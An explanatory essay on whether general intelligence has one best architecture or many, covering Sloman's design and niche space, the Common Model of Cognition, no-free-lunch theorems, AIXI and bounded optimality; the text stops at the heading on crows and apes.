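# Does general intelligence have one best architecture or many workable ones?

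## What the question asks and where it comes from

General intelligence is the ability to reach a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. Humans have it to some degree, and many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) want to build machines that have it. They disagree about whether it requires one particular kind of internal organisation or whether many kinds would work, and, if many would, whether one is best.

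In *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (1996), the British philosopher Aaron Sloman argued that intelligence has no unique design. He pointed to the diversity of animals, to people as different as Newton and Mozart, and to how one person's abilities change between infancy and old age. Researchers in a rival tradition, influenced most by the American computer scientist and psychologist Allen Newell, look for a single organisation beneath all human thought. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because several of the words in the dispute have more than one meaning.

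### The terms

Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, defines intelligence mainly by the variety of environments an agent can adapt to, so an agent shows intelligence when it adapts to a completely new type of environment. A woman who moves to a country whose language she does not speak, and a year later has a job, knows the buses and can fill in a tax form, has general intelligence in this sense. A pocket calculator is better than she is at long division but cannot do any of these other things.

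An architecture is the large-scale division of a system into parts with different functions, together with the links between those parts. A restaurant, for example, has a kitchen, a dining room, a till, and a hatch for passing orders in and plates out. Changing the menu or retraining the cooks leaves the architecture as it was, but closing the kitchen and having guests cook at their tables changes it. Sloman noted that computer scientists often use the word for the lowest-level physical machinery, whereas he meant something closer to the architecture of a building or a large organisation. In this sense, a system's architecture doesn't depend on whether its parts are made of neurons or silicon.

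A capability profile lists how well an agent does on each of several separate abilities, without combining the results into one score. An example is a school report that gives a grade for each subject but no overall average.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A pupil with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than most to be good at arithmetic. Psychologists summarise this tendency with a statistical factor called the general factor, or g. Because g describes a pattern in the scores of many people, someone with a high g can still be much better at some tests than others, and it takes further argument to show that anything inside a single mind corresponds to g.

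In *The evolution of what?*, Sloman (1998) called the variety of possible architectures "design space" and the variety of environments, tasks and roles that suit them "niche space". A niche, in his use, is the set of tasks, surroundings and resource limits that a design has to meet. A cargo bicycle suits delivering parcels in an old town with narrow streets, and a lorry suits moving furniture between cities, so it makes little sense to ask which is the better vehicle without naming the job. A design is viable if it is good enough for its niche, even if a better one exists. It is optimal only if it scores highest on a stated measure, over stated tasks, within stated resources.

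### Sloman's argument

Sloman had laid the groundwork in a 1984 paper, *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. Minds differ between adults and children, between humans and chimpanzees or mice, and between all of these and machines. He proposed that philosophers and scientists map such differences instead of looking for a single line between things that have minds and things that lack them. As Shanahan explains the phrase, the space of possible minds includes extraterrestrial minds, forms of life that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone might build. The minds anyone has studied are therefore a small sample, and probably an unrepresentative one. A feature they all share might be necessary for intelligence, or they might have it only because of their shared ancestry.

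In 1996 he took up the more practical question of how to give a complete agent human-like powers. He complained that most researchers studied components such as vision or planning and seldom asked how to put everything together. He listed the tasks such an agent must perform. Some are external, such as finding food, avoiding predators and making tools. Many more are internal, such as interpreting sensory input, generating motives and choosing among them, making plans, noticing inconsistencies and monitoring its own processing.

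Sloman argued from that list that different kinds of agent may have different subsets of these capabilities. Even humans vary enormously, especially at the extremes, for which he named Newton, Mozart and "idiot savants" (an old term for people who combine a striking skill with a serious general disability). Each person's set also changes over a lifetime, as observation of young children and studies of ageing show. He concluded that we should not assume an intelligent agent has a fixed architecture. Learning and development may add major new collections of capabilities, or new links between old ones, and some people seem to go on extending their architectures for longer than others. He suspected that much of the power of the human design comes from this potential for self-modification and from the variety it produces within a cooperating community.

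He then argued that more than one design can generally meet the same set of requirements, which he called a niche. Comparing designs across niches seldom gives a plain yes or no, because speed, running costs, generality, precision and adaptability trade off against one another. On this view, no single test of intelligence is enough either. The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, covers a tiny part of the range of possible niches, so a machine could pass it easily and still be unable to learn to fly an airliner. He cited biological diversity as evidence that many architectures can succeed, and in different ways.

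Sloman's most concrete link between a niche and an architecture concerns two kinds of control. In a reactive system, a response follows as soon as its triggering conditions occur, unless another reaction inhibits it. Sloman thought that insects might work like this, and perhaps also deer, which can run with the herd soon after birth. Such a system does well as long as it has a response for each situation it meets. In a new situation, the agent has to assemble a new combination of actions, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the length of the plan. If a plan has K steps, each chosen from N types of action, there are about N^K possible plans, so ten steps and twenty types of action give about ten trillion. An animal that tried them out in the world would run out of time or be caught by a predator. A deliberative system builds candidate plans in a temporary memory, evaluates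 them against a model, and acts on the one it selects. Sloman added a third kind of control, meta-management, which monitors the deliberation itself and can detect, for instance, that the agent is wasting hours on unsolvable problems.

Here he argues from requirements to architecture. A world full of novelty favours having a workspace for hypothetical plans, while a stable world does not. This argument is also more specific than anything he drew from Newton or Mozart.

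Sloman was in places more cautious than his heading, "There is no unique design for intelligence". He wrote that researchers knew little about the space of possible architectures and could not yet choose one, or even a sub-class. That is a good reason not to assume a single design. But in his abstract he went further, writing that there is no one optimal design, "as biological diversity on earth shows". If many species get by with many architectures, that shows only that many architectures are viable. One of them might still score highest on some stated measure. Theorems about optimal agents bear as much as zoology on whether there is a measure for which that result would be meaningful.

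### Three claims that need separate evidence

The argument runs together three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- Agents need different capabilities.
- Agents need different architectures.
- An agent's architecture changes over its life.

Few people would dispute the claim about capabilities, and Sloman's cases support it directly. He can infer different architectures from it only by also assuming that a difference in what two agents can do comes from a difference in how they are organised, which is often not the case.

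*A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* (Rosenbloom, 2025) divides theories of whole minds into an architecture and its "variable content." The architecture is the fixed structures and processes, such as memories and learning mechanisms, and the content is the knowledge, skills and parameter values. A system needs both to do anything much. Rosenbloom illustrates this with Newton's law of gravitation, where the equation is the architecture and the masses and distance are the content. The same equation, with different values, describes the fall of an apple and the orbit of the moon.

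The same holds for neural networks. If two copies of one network, with the same layers and connections, are trained on different data, one on records of chess games and the other on French newspapers, the first will propose reasonable chess moves but write no French, and the second will write French but propose no reasonable moves. Their capability profiles hardly overlap, yet their architectures are identical. Researchers routinely train copies of the same network on different data. Rosenbloom cites Centaur, a model of human behaviour made by further training a version of Meta's language model Llama 3 on the results of 160 psychological experiments. Tuning can also give identical architectures different capabilities, without adding any knowledge. If one of two identical burglar alarms is set to be sensitive and the other is not, the sensitive one will detect every intruder but also be set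 off by many cats, while the other will miss some intruders and be set off by fewer cats.

We also cannot infer that two agents share an architecture because they have the same capabilities. According to Sloman, several designs can usually meet a single set of requirements, so the agents may be organised quite differently inside. Two agents may therefore differ in their capabilities, in their architecture, or only in what they have learned and how their parts are tuned. Their behaviour alone can establish that their capabilities differ, but not whether their architecture, learning or tuning does.

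This weakens the human cases considerably. Newton and Mozart might have shared one architecture, with much of the contrast between them coming from decades spent on mathematics or music. Sloman came close to granting this when he remarked, in an aside on evaluating models, that humans who share many design features still differ in behaviour and capabilities. If so, a difference in capabilities between two humans is not by itself evidence that their designs differ.

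The claim about lifelong change has a similar problem. Sloman compared a tadpole becoming a frog with a helpless infant becoming a quantum physicist. The tadpole grows legs and lungs, so its design has clearly changed. The physicist may have acquired a new design, or may have spent thirty years adding knowledge to one that was largely in place early on. Sloman's account of skill learning has the same ambiguity. A learner driver at first works out each action deliberately. With practice, the solution moves to the reactive system, where it can run while the driver thinks about something else. This doesn't change the division between reactive and deliberative control.

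Some of this disagreement is about what counts as architecture. Sloman counted new links between old capabilities as a change of architecture, while Rosenbloom treats links as part of the variable content. A workable rule is to go by scale. A new pathway between two large parts, such as the systems for vision and planning, changes the architecture, but a new association between two facts inside one memory does not. The rule leaves borderline cases, and there may be many of them in development.

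### The case for one architecture

Newell (1992), in *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, was concerned that psychology had collected many reliable regularities and many small theories to explain them, but little to connect them. He called for theories that use one set of mechanisms to explain the full range of human perception, thought and action. As an example he offered Soar, a cognitive architecture implemented as working software, and applied it to quick responses, typing, memory, logic puzzles, syllogisms and understanding sentences.

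Newell also applied Soar to child development, which bears directly on Sloman's claim about change. In the balance-beam task, a child predicts which way a beam will tip when weights hang at various distances from its centre. Children use a series of better rules as they grow older. Newell used Soar to account for these transitions, which suggests that a child's thinking can pass through distinct stages while the architecture stays the same and only its contents grow. He conceded that his treatments varied in depth and adequacy, so the balance-beam example shows only that such an explanation is possible. He also presented Soar as one candidate among others, writing that "there must be multiple attempts", by which he meant several theories of the human mind proposed in search of one true account.

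In 2017 three builders of cognitive architectures, John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom, tried to write down what the attempts had come to agree on. They first called the result a standard model of the mind, and it now goes by the name Common Model of Cognition. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, describe it as an abstract consensus about human-like minds. It has these components:

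- Perception, which delivers information about the surroundings.
- Working memory, a short-term store that holds the agent's current goals and its understanding of the situation.
- Procedural long-term memory, which holds knowledge about how to select and carry out actions.
- Declarative long-term memory, which holds facts.
- Motor control, which acts on the world.
- Learning mechanisms, which automatically and gradually modify both long-term memories.

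These modules work together in a repeating cycle. At each step, procedural memory tests the contents of working memory and selects a single action, which changes working memory for the next step. Every other module has a buffer, a reserved area of working memory through which it receives requests and returns results. If somebody asks for the capital of Peru, one action puts a request into the buffer for declarative memory, the word "Lima" comes back, and a later action passes it to the module that controls speech. On this account, reasoning is a long sequence of such steps.

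If the model is right, Newton and Mozart had the same modules and the same cycle, and they differed mostly in what their long-term memories held. The view is simple, and it explains both why people vary so much and why nearly all of them can learn to talk, plan a journey and follow a recipe.

The 2025 extension applies this economy to metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, which is much the same work that Sloman gave to meta-management. Some designers put special monitoring modules on top of ordinary cognition, but Laird and colleagues propose that the ordinary cycle operate on information about the agent itself, with only three additions. Each module gets a buffer that reports the module's state, such as a failed retrieval. An episodic memory records past sequences of working memory. Working memory can also hold imagined past or future states, marked so that the agent does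 not confuse them with reality.

They illustrate the proposal with a one-armed robot that puts leftovers into a refrigerator, opening and closing the door for every item. Its instructor tells it to do better. The robot recalls the episode, detects that it keeps returning to the same situation, imagines that situation again with items still to store, and learns to inhibit the closing action. This involves no separate supervisor. Sloman conceded that his meta-management might have a lot in common with deliberation, but kept the two separate because he conjectured that many animals deliberate without monitoring themselves. So people trying to describe the same species have proposed two architectures for the same capability.

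The consensus is also looser than its name suggests, because it describes one architecture only at a fairly high level of abstraction and leaves room for several more detailed ones. Laird and colleagues compare three: Soar, Sigma, and ACT-R, which psychologists use widely to model experiments. Soar has separate memories for facts and for episodes, while ACT-R and Sigma have a single declarative store. When Soar or Sigma cannot choose an action, it automatically opens a workspace for the difficulty, whereas ACT-R relies on conventions that the modeller supplies. The list of parts is also still growing. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2024) would add two linked modules, one for emotion and one for metacognitive assessment.

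The evidence for the Common Model is suggestive. Rosenbloom reports a 2021 test in which Stocco and colleagues used it to predict how functional circuits in the human brain connect with one another. Its predictions were more accurate than those of standard neuroscience models. Results that bear on architecture itself are rare, but this one concerns only human brains, and Rosenbloom co-authored the model he is assessing. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord object that the model has a glaring omission and rests on doubtful standards of evidence for convergence, though they allow that both problems may be solvable. The worry about convergence seems well placed. Rosenbloom helped build both Soar and Sigma, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between systems built by unconnected researchers.

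Defenders of a single best design have a better reply to Sloman than the Common Model alone. The diversity he describes comes from animals in particular niches, and different niches can be expected to favor different designs. But general intelligence amounts to a niche of its own, where an agent has to succeed nearly everywhere, including in new places. Requirements that broad might leave a designer little freedom. Any agent that meets them presumably has to keep track of its present situation, store facts and skills, and try out plans before acting. Sloman himself argued that agents need the last of these to cope with novelty. The existence of many specialist designs would then be compatible with a single design for generalists.

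The argument is serious and could be right, but it has two weaknesses. First, a list of necessary functions doesn't determine an architecture, because designers can divide the same functions among parts in several ways, as the two accounts of metacognition illustrate. Second, general agents still face limits on weight, energy and speed. These limits differ between agents and may favour different designs even when the range of tasks is the same.

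### Realists and pluralists

The dispute over architectures stems from an older one about what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a spectrum of views from realism to pluralism. Realists hold that intelligence is the same computational process in every system, that science can discover this process, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. The paper's leading example of work in this spirit is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Pluralists hold that intelligence consists of many processes with no common measure, that each makes sense only in the environment that shaped it, and that ranking systems against each other is impossible or meaningless.

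Pluralists and realists disagree about what ant navigation shows. Desert ants find their way home across featureless ground by keeping track of the distance and direction they have travelled. That method would do badly in a forest, which has many obstacles and landmarks. Pluralists conclude that the best method depends on context. Realists answer that ants and humans solve the same abstract problem, path planning under uncertainty, and only implement the solution differently. Pluralists reply that "path planning" is a category the observer has imposed, and that ants and humans never faced the same problem. More observations of ants will not settle this, because the two sides disagree about what counts as the same problem.

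Arguments about g follow the same lines. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists treat it as a sign of a unified mental capacity, while pluralists treat it as a useful summary that may not correspond to anything in nature.

In AI the best-known example is the scaling law, the regular improvement in a model's performance as its size and training data increase. Realists take smooth gains across many kinds of task as a sign that models are converging on a universal process, while pluralists see systems getting better at the tests people have chosen. The two camps also interpret failures differently. In 2023 Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft called OpenAI's GPT-4 an early and incomplete form of general intelligence, and they described its weakness at long-term planning as a missing component that further engineering could supply. A pluralist would take the same weakness as a sign that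 the model's process is different in kind from human thought. Oldenburg and colleagues present the Microsoft paper and a sceptical one by Melanie Mitchell as two readings of the same data. The comparison is imperfect because Mitchell wrote in 2021, two years before GPT-4 came out.

The disagreement persists because scores measure capabilities, while the dispute is about what produces them. Each camp therefore interprets the scores according to what it already believes about intelligence. A typical scaling curve, for example, compares larger and smaller versions of one architecture, each trained separately. It shows what size and learning can add to that design, but not whether a different design would have done as well or better with the same resources.

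Both positions have problems. A realist who wants a single ranking has to decide how much weight to give each environment, and an agent that wins under one set of weights may lose under another. As Oldenburg and colleagues point out, a pluralist who judges every creature only by its own surroundings ends up calling every surviving species intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Many researchers hold a view between the two. A researcher can believe in a universal process and still test one domain at a time, because no trustworthy universal test exists yet.

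Sloman also belongs in this middle ground, despite his heading. Like the pluralists, he denied that one architecture is right for every purpose. But he also wanted to evaluate designs against niches and describe the trade-offs between them, which a strict pluralist would say is impossible across different kinds of creature. On his view, it makes sense to ask which of two designs does a given job better with given resources.

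## Defining "optimal": what the theorems allow

Which architecture is best depends on the choice of tasks, measure and resources, just as the winner of a decathlon depends on the events and the points table. Several theorems about learners and agents also depend on an assumption about the tasks, the measure or the resources, though some seem to prove that no design can be best and others that one particular agent is. That assumption is usually the main reason for the theorem's conclusion.

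### No free lunch

In 1996 David Wolpert proved a "no free lunch" theorem for learning. A learner here is any procedure that uses labelled examples to predict the labels of examples it has not seen. Wolpert showed that if every possible labelling is equally likely, all learners have the same average accuracy on the unseen examples. With two possible labels, that accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

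A small example shows why. Each of three kinds of mushroom, red, brown and white, is either safe or poisonous, so there are eight possible worlds (2 × 2 × 2). A forager has learned about the red and the brown and must guess about the white. Suppose one learner predicts that the white will match the other two when they agree, and predicts "safe" when they disagree. A contrary learner always predicts the opposite.

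| Red | Brown | White (the truth) | Matching learner | Contrary learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | safe | right | wrong |
| safe | safe | poisonous | wrong | right |
| safe | poisonous | safe | right | wrong |
| safe | poisonous | poisonous | wrong | right |
| poisonous | safe | safe | right | wrong |
| poisonous | safe | poisonous | wrong | right |
| poisonous | poisonous | safe | wrong | right |
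| poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |

Each learner is right in four worlds out of eight. No learner could do better, because the worlds come in pairs that agree about red and brown and differ about white. A learner has the same evidence in both worlds of a pair, so it makes the same guess in both and is right in exactly one.

In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready published a similar result for search, where the aim is to find a good solution among many candidates. Any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so a method that always moves towards better solutions does no better on average than one that always moves towards worse ones.

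The lack of an overall winner does not support Sloman's claim that many architectures succeed, because that claim requires a world in which success is possible. If the world were an even mixture of all possible problems, no architecture would do better than chance at anything new, and an animal would gain nothing by learning.

A related theorem, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, makes no assumption about how likely each problem is. For every learner, there is some task on which it will probably do badly while another learner gets everything right, so no learner is best at every task. But the task on which a given learner fails may never arise in practice.

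### Why real problems are not a random sample

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that Wolpert's theorem has little direct bearing on real learning, because real problems look nothing like a random sample of possible ones. They measure the difference with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A very short program can print "01" a million times, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to contain the whole list.

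Nearly all possible data are like the coin tosses. The probability that a program can shorten a random string of bits by k bits or more is at most 2^(1−k), which is about one in 500,000 for 20 bits. Treating all labellings as equally likely therefore means assuming that there is almost never a pattern to find. Real data do have patterns. When Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of standard datasets, they made the labels much smaller for most datasets, even after counting the size of the network.

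Goldblum and colleagues then tested convolutional networks on data they weren't designed for. These networks are designed for images and built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. The researchers trained them on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web links, with each column turned into a pixel. Neighbouring pixels had no particular connection, yet the networks still predicted well. The researchers attribute this to a general bias towards simple patterns, which is useful wherever the true pattern is fairly simple.

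Language models seem to share this preference for simplicity. OpenAI's GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences as their complexity rose. Untrained copies of the earlier GPT-2, with random starting values, also tended to produce simple sequences. Their preference must therefore come from the architecture and the way engineers set those values. But convolutional networks and language models are built quite differently, so while a preference for simplicity may be necessary for a good general learner, it still leaves several candidate architectures.

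The most direct evidence that one learner can replace several specialists comes from a pair of image classifiers. GoogLeNet, a small network, does well on small collections of images and poorly on a very large one, while ViT-B/16, a bigger network, does the reverse. Goldblum and colleagues combined the outputs of the two and added a penalty for relying on the bigger one. The combination did well on both small and large collections, so nobody had to choose between the networks by hand. However, it had to run both networks, and the researchers compared accuracy, not how much computation each approach used.

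That omission matters because generality can require little of one resource and a lot of another. Goldblum and colleagues consider a system that chooses among 100 million candidate models by testing each on 20,000 examples. They calculate that, with a probability above 99%, the winner's error rate on new examples would differ from its error rate in the test by less than 3.4%. The choice therefore needs surprisingly little data, but it requires running 100 million models, and the researchers call the procedure impractical.

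The no free lunch theorem therefore doesn't rule out a best general design for the world we live in, but the reply doesn't identify one either. It shows that a single learner can be good at many tasks, which makes that learner viable. Goldblum and colleagues point out that even the transformer, the network design behind most language models, has limits. It spends a bounded amount of computation on each input, so it can't carry out many simple procedures that would generalise well.

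### A measure over every environment

Once some problems count for more than others, designs can differ in their overall scores. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for weights that would not depend on any particular species or culture. They imagined an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's intelligence is then

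Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E.

The terms have these meanings:

- π is the agent, treated purely as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action.
- μ is one environment, including whatever it rewards, so each environment also sets a goal.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
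- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, in bits, on a chosen "reference machine". The reference machine is roughly the programming language in which one counts the length of programs.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the final score.

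An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million, so success in the simpler one counts about a thousand times as much. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter's weights similarly favor agents that expect the simpler pattern.

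The measure's ranking of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, shows the effect of the weights. Deep Blue scores close to the top in one fairly complex environment but fails in nearly all the others, so its total is very low. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, and acts at random one time in ten. This program can exploit some regularity in almost every environment, so it outranks Deep Blue. Someone who wanted to win at chess would rightly rank Deep Blue higher.

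### Why AIXI comes first, and what that proves

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has the highest possible score. Before each action, it weights every environment in E by how simple the environment is and how well it accounts for the agent's experience so far. Then it works out the expected future reward of every course of action and takes the first step of the best one.

AIXI gets the highest score on Legg and Hutter's measure because the measure adds up rewards with the same weights that AIXI uses to choose its actions. Legg and Hutter say they derived the measure from earlier work built around AIXI. Leike proves in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that a policy (a complete rule for choosing actions) has the highest score exactly when it maximises expected reward under those weights, a result he calls unsurprising. So AIXI is optimal largely because of how Legg and Hutter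 defined the score. That doesn't make the definition a bad one, but AIXI's optimality tells us little about the minds that could exist.

AIXI is also best only on average. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who asks "Yes or no?" about each of twenty $10 notes and hands over the note if the player says "yes". After twelve rounds any sensible player will say "yes" again, but this questioner shoots anyone who says it in the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and live. That player did better in this environment, but "yes" was still the better choice given what was known.

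AIXI is a policy, which matters even more for the dispute about architectures. It specifies an action for each possible history but not how a system would arrive at that action. Two agents with completely different parts get the same score if they behave the same way. Legg and Hutter wanted this, since they hold that an agent's inner workings are irrelevant if it performs well in a wide range of environments. A unique winner under their measure would therefore be a unique way of behaving, which many architectures might produce, or none.

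No one could build AIXI. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and even if one could, working out the expected rewards would take far too much computation. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that programs can get close to AIXI's score, but the proof relies on a very odd design. The program stores what AIXI would do for the first k steps in a lookup table, then repeats one arbitrary action. The proof assumes that later rewards count for less and less, so if k is large enough, the bad behaviour at the end hardly affects the score.

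Such a table plans nothing and learns nothing, yet by this measure it is nearly the best agent possible. It is a bad design because of its size, which the measure ignores. If the agent could receive ten different percepts (each an observation together with a reward) at each step, a table for thirty steps would need more than 10^29 entries, and nobody has a general method for filling them in.

### How the reference machine changes the ranking

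Changing the reference machine changes the length of every program by at most a fixed amount, because one machine can simulate another using a translation program. In pure prediction, a bad starting assumption therefore causes only a limited number of mistakes, since the predictor learns the right answer after each guess. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so if its starting assumptions stop it from trying something, it may never find out that they were wrong.

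Leike and Hutter turn this into a proof. For any policy that a program can carry out, such as doing nothing, they construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent departs from the policy, the reward is zero from then on. They choose a reference machine on which this environment has a large weight and call the resulting set of weights a dogmatic prior.

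Suppose that AIXI, with this prior, gives the threatening environment a weight of about 0.91 and everything else a weight of 0.09, and that its expected reward from doing nothing is 0.3. If it acts, it gets nothing in the threatening environment and at most 1 in the others, so its expected reward is at most 0.09. That is less than 0.3, so it does nothing. The threatening environment looks exactly like the ordinary ones to an agent that does nothing, so the evidence never changes the weights. AIXI can go on doing nothing for as long as the expected reward from doing so stays high enough.

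An AIXI built on one reference machine can get almost the lowest possible score when a different machine sets the weights. Leike and Hutter titled this corollary "Some AIXIs are Stupid". Any policy that a program can carry out, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine.

Pareto optimality does not require weighting the environments, but over all computable environments it rules out no policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets this standard, because whenever a rival would choose differently, some environment rewards the original choice forever and punishes the rival's.

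A defender of AIXI can reply that dogmatic priors are contrived. Legg and Hutter had acknowledged that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Allowing only machines that can simulate an ordinary machine with a short translation program would not exclude every dogmatic machine. With the threshold in the proof set at one in a thousand, a dogmatic machine needs only ten extra bits to simulate an ordinary one.

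Leike and Hutter also considered an optimality standard that does not depend on the reference machine. It requires an agent's average performance to approach the best possible in every environment over time. AIXI fails, and an agent called BayesExp, which explores more, passes. But few designers would consider an agent the best just because it passes. BayesExp has to try actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be disastrous, and an agent can also pass by falling into a trap from which no action leads anywhere better.

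The proofs show that mathematics alone does not single out one best agent. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give each environment, and a bad choice can rank an agent that does nothing near the top. The proofs leave open whether most reasonable sets of weights would give similar rankings.

### Limits on time and memory

Legg and Hutter deliberately left resources out of their definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because it had a smaller brain. This is a reasonable point about the word "intelligence", but it is much less helpful for choosing a design, since a real agent has to act in limited time.

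*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) includes the machine's limits in its definition of the best design. An agent has bounded optimality if, in a given set of environments, its program does at least as well as any other program the same machine could run. The best program is the l that maximises V(l, M, E), where M is the machine and E is the set of environments, each with its probability. The paper uses "architecture" to mean the machine M, whereas what Sloman called an architecture is part of the program.

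The definition excludes ideals that no machine could achieve. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules. An optimum therefore always exists for a machine with finite memory, although several programs may tie for it and finding one may be hopeless.

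Russell and Subramanian worked out simple cases in full. One was a machine that reads the postcodes on letters and has to finish with each letter before the next arrives. In a small example, it can use any of three procedures:

- a quick one that takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2
- a medium one that takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5
- a slow one that takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7

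If the deadline is known, the best program is the single best procedure that finishes in time, which is the quick one for a deadline of 3 seconds, the medium one for 6 and the slow one for 8. The best design changes with the deadline, even though the task and the machine stay the same.

Now suppose the deadline could fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. The slow procedure finishes in time on only three letters in ten, so its expected score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the machine runs the quick procedure and then the medium one, it can return the quick result when the deadline falls before the medium one finishes. This happens half the time, and three times in ten the deadline falls after both have finished. The expected score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The medium procedure alone also scores 0.25, since it finishes in time on half the letters. No combination does better, so two different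 programs are optimal.

When there are more procedures to choose from, a combination can do better than any single one. In a simulation with 40 neural networks of different speeds, the best sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same machine when letters arrived every ten seconds on average. The advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable. Russell and Subramanian suggest that a set of default responses, from crude to sophisticated, is probably a good design for any agent that faces unexpected demands.

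They also built a universal program that needs no information about which deadlines are likely. It runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, one after the other. On the machine just described, it would score only 0.16, against 0.25 for the programs that suit those deadlines. On a machine four times as fast, it is at least as good at every moment as the specialised program was on the slower machine. The extra speed therefore makes up for not knowing the deadlines on a single task, but the result does not extend to different tasks.

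These proofs concern very simple agents. Russell and Subramanian expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve with a wider choice of programs. They speculated that the best designs would stay the same over fairly wide ranges of machines and environments if one ignores constant-factor differences in speed, as computer scientists often do when they compare algorithms. That would support the case for one architecture if it held for complex agents. Realists about intelligence can accept resource limits in any case, because their position, as Oldenburg and colleagues describe it, allows different systems to be optimal under different limits.

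### A reflex design, a planner and a combination

How much performance a design loses by being general can by itself decide whether one architecture is best. In an example with invented scores, a reflex design, which responds at once with a stored reaction, scores 8 on tasks that demand a fast response and 3 on tasks that allow time for thought. A planner scores 2 on the fast tasks, because it is often too late, and 9 on the slow ones.

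Let p be the share of tasks that are fast. The reflex design averages 8p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 5p, and the planner averages 2p + 9(1 − p), or 9 − 7p. They tie at 5.5 when p = 1/2. The planner has the higher average when p is smaller, and the reflex design when p is larger.

A combined design contains both methods and picks the right one for each task. Carrying both and choosing between them takes time and energy, which lowers its score by 1 point on every task. It therefore scores 7 on fast tasks and 8 on slow ones, an average of 8 − p. This is higher than the planner's average when p is above 1/6 and the reflex design's when p is below 5/6, so the combined design is the best of the three only between those values.

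If the penalty is 3 points, the combined design scores 5 and 6, for an average of 6 − p. It now beats the planner only when p is above 1/2 and beats the reflex design only when p is below 1/2, so it never beats both. When p is 1/2, all three designs tie.

| Share of fast tasks | Reflex design | Planner | Combined, cost 1 | Combined, cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
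| 90% | 7.5 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 5.1 |

For any penalty c below 3 points, the combined design wins when p, the share of fast tasks, lies between c/6 and 1 − c/6. With a penalty of 2 points, for instance, it wins when between one third and two thirds of the tasks are fast. So a general design can be best over a broad mix of tasks and still lose to specialists in narrow niches. The larger the penalty for generality, the broader the mix has to be.

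The choice of measure can also reverse the result. Average scores suit an agent that can make up for a bad day with a good one, but the worst score matters more for an animal that a single bad enough day would kill. The worst score is 3 for the reflex design, 2 for the planner and 5 for the combined design with a 3-point penalty. The combined design, which never wins on average, is therefore the best by this measure, even though the tasks and penalties are the same.

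This gives some support to the argument that general intelligence is its own niche with its own best design. If an agent's tasks are varied enough and the penalty for switching between methods is small enough, a generalist wins. But the scores don't determine how to build the generalist. A designer could give it two separate mechanisms and a switch, or a planner that stores its finished plans as quick reactions, as happens when Sloman's learner driver becomes skilled. If each design loses 1 point, they tie as best architectures.

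## Reading the evidence from other animals

Sloman's main evidence that many architectures can succeed was the diversity of animals, but that diversity alone shows only that animals differ in what they can do. Better evidence would be two species that do similar things with brains that divide the work differently. Biologists often present crows and apes as such a pair, though both may have the same architecture, which evolved twice from different tissue.

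### Crows and apes

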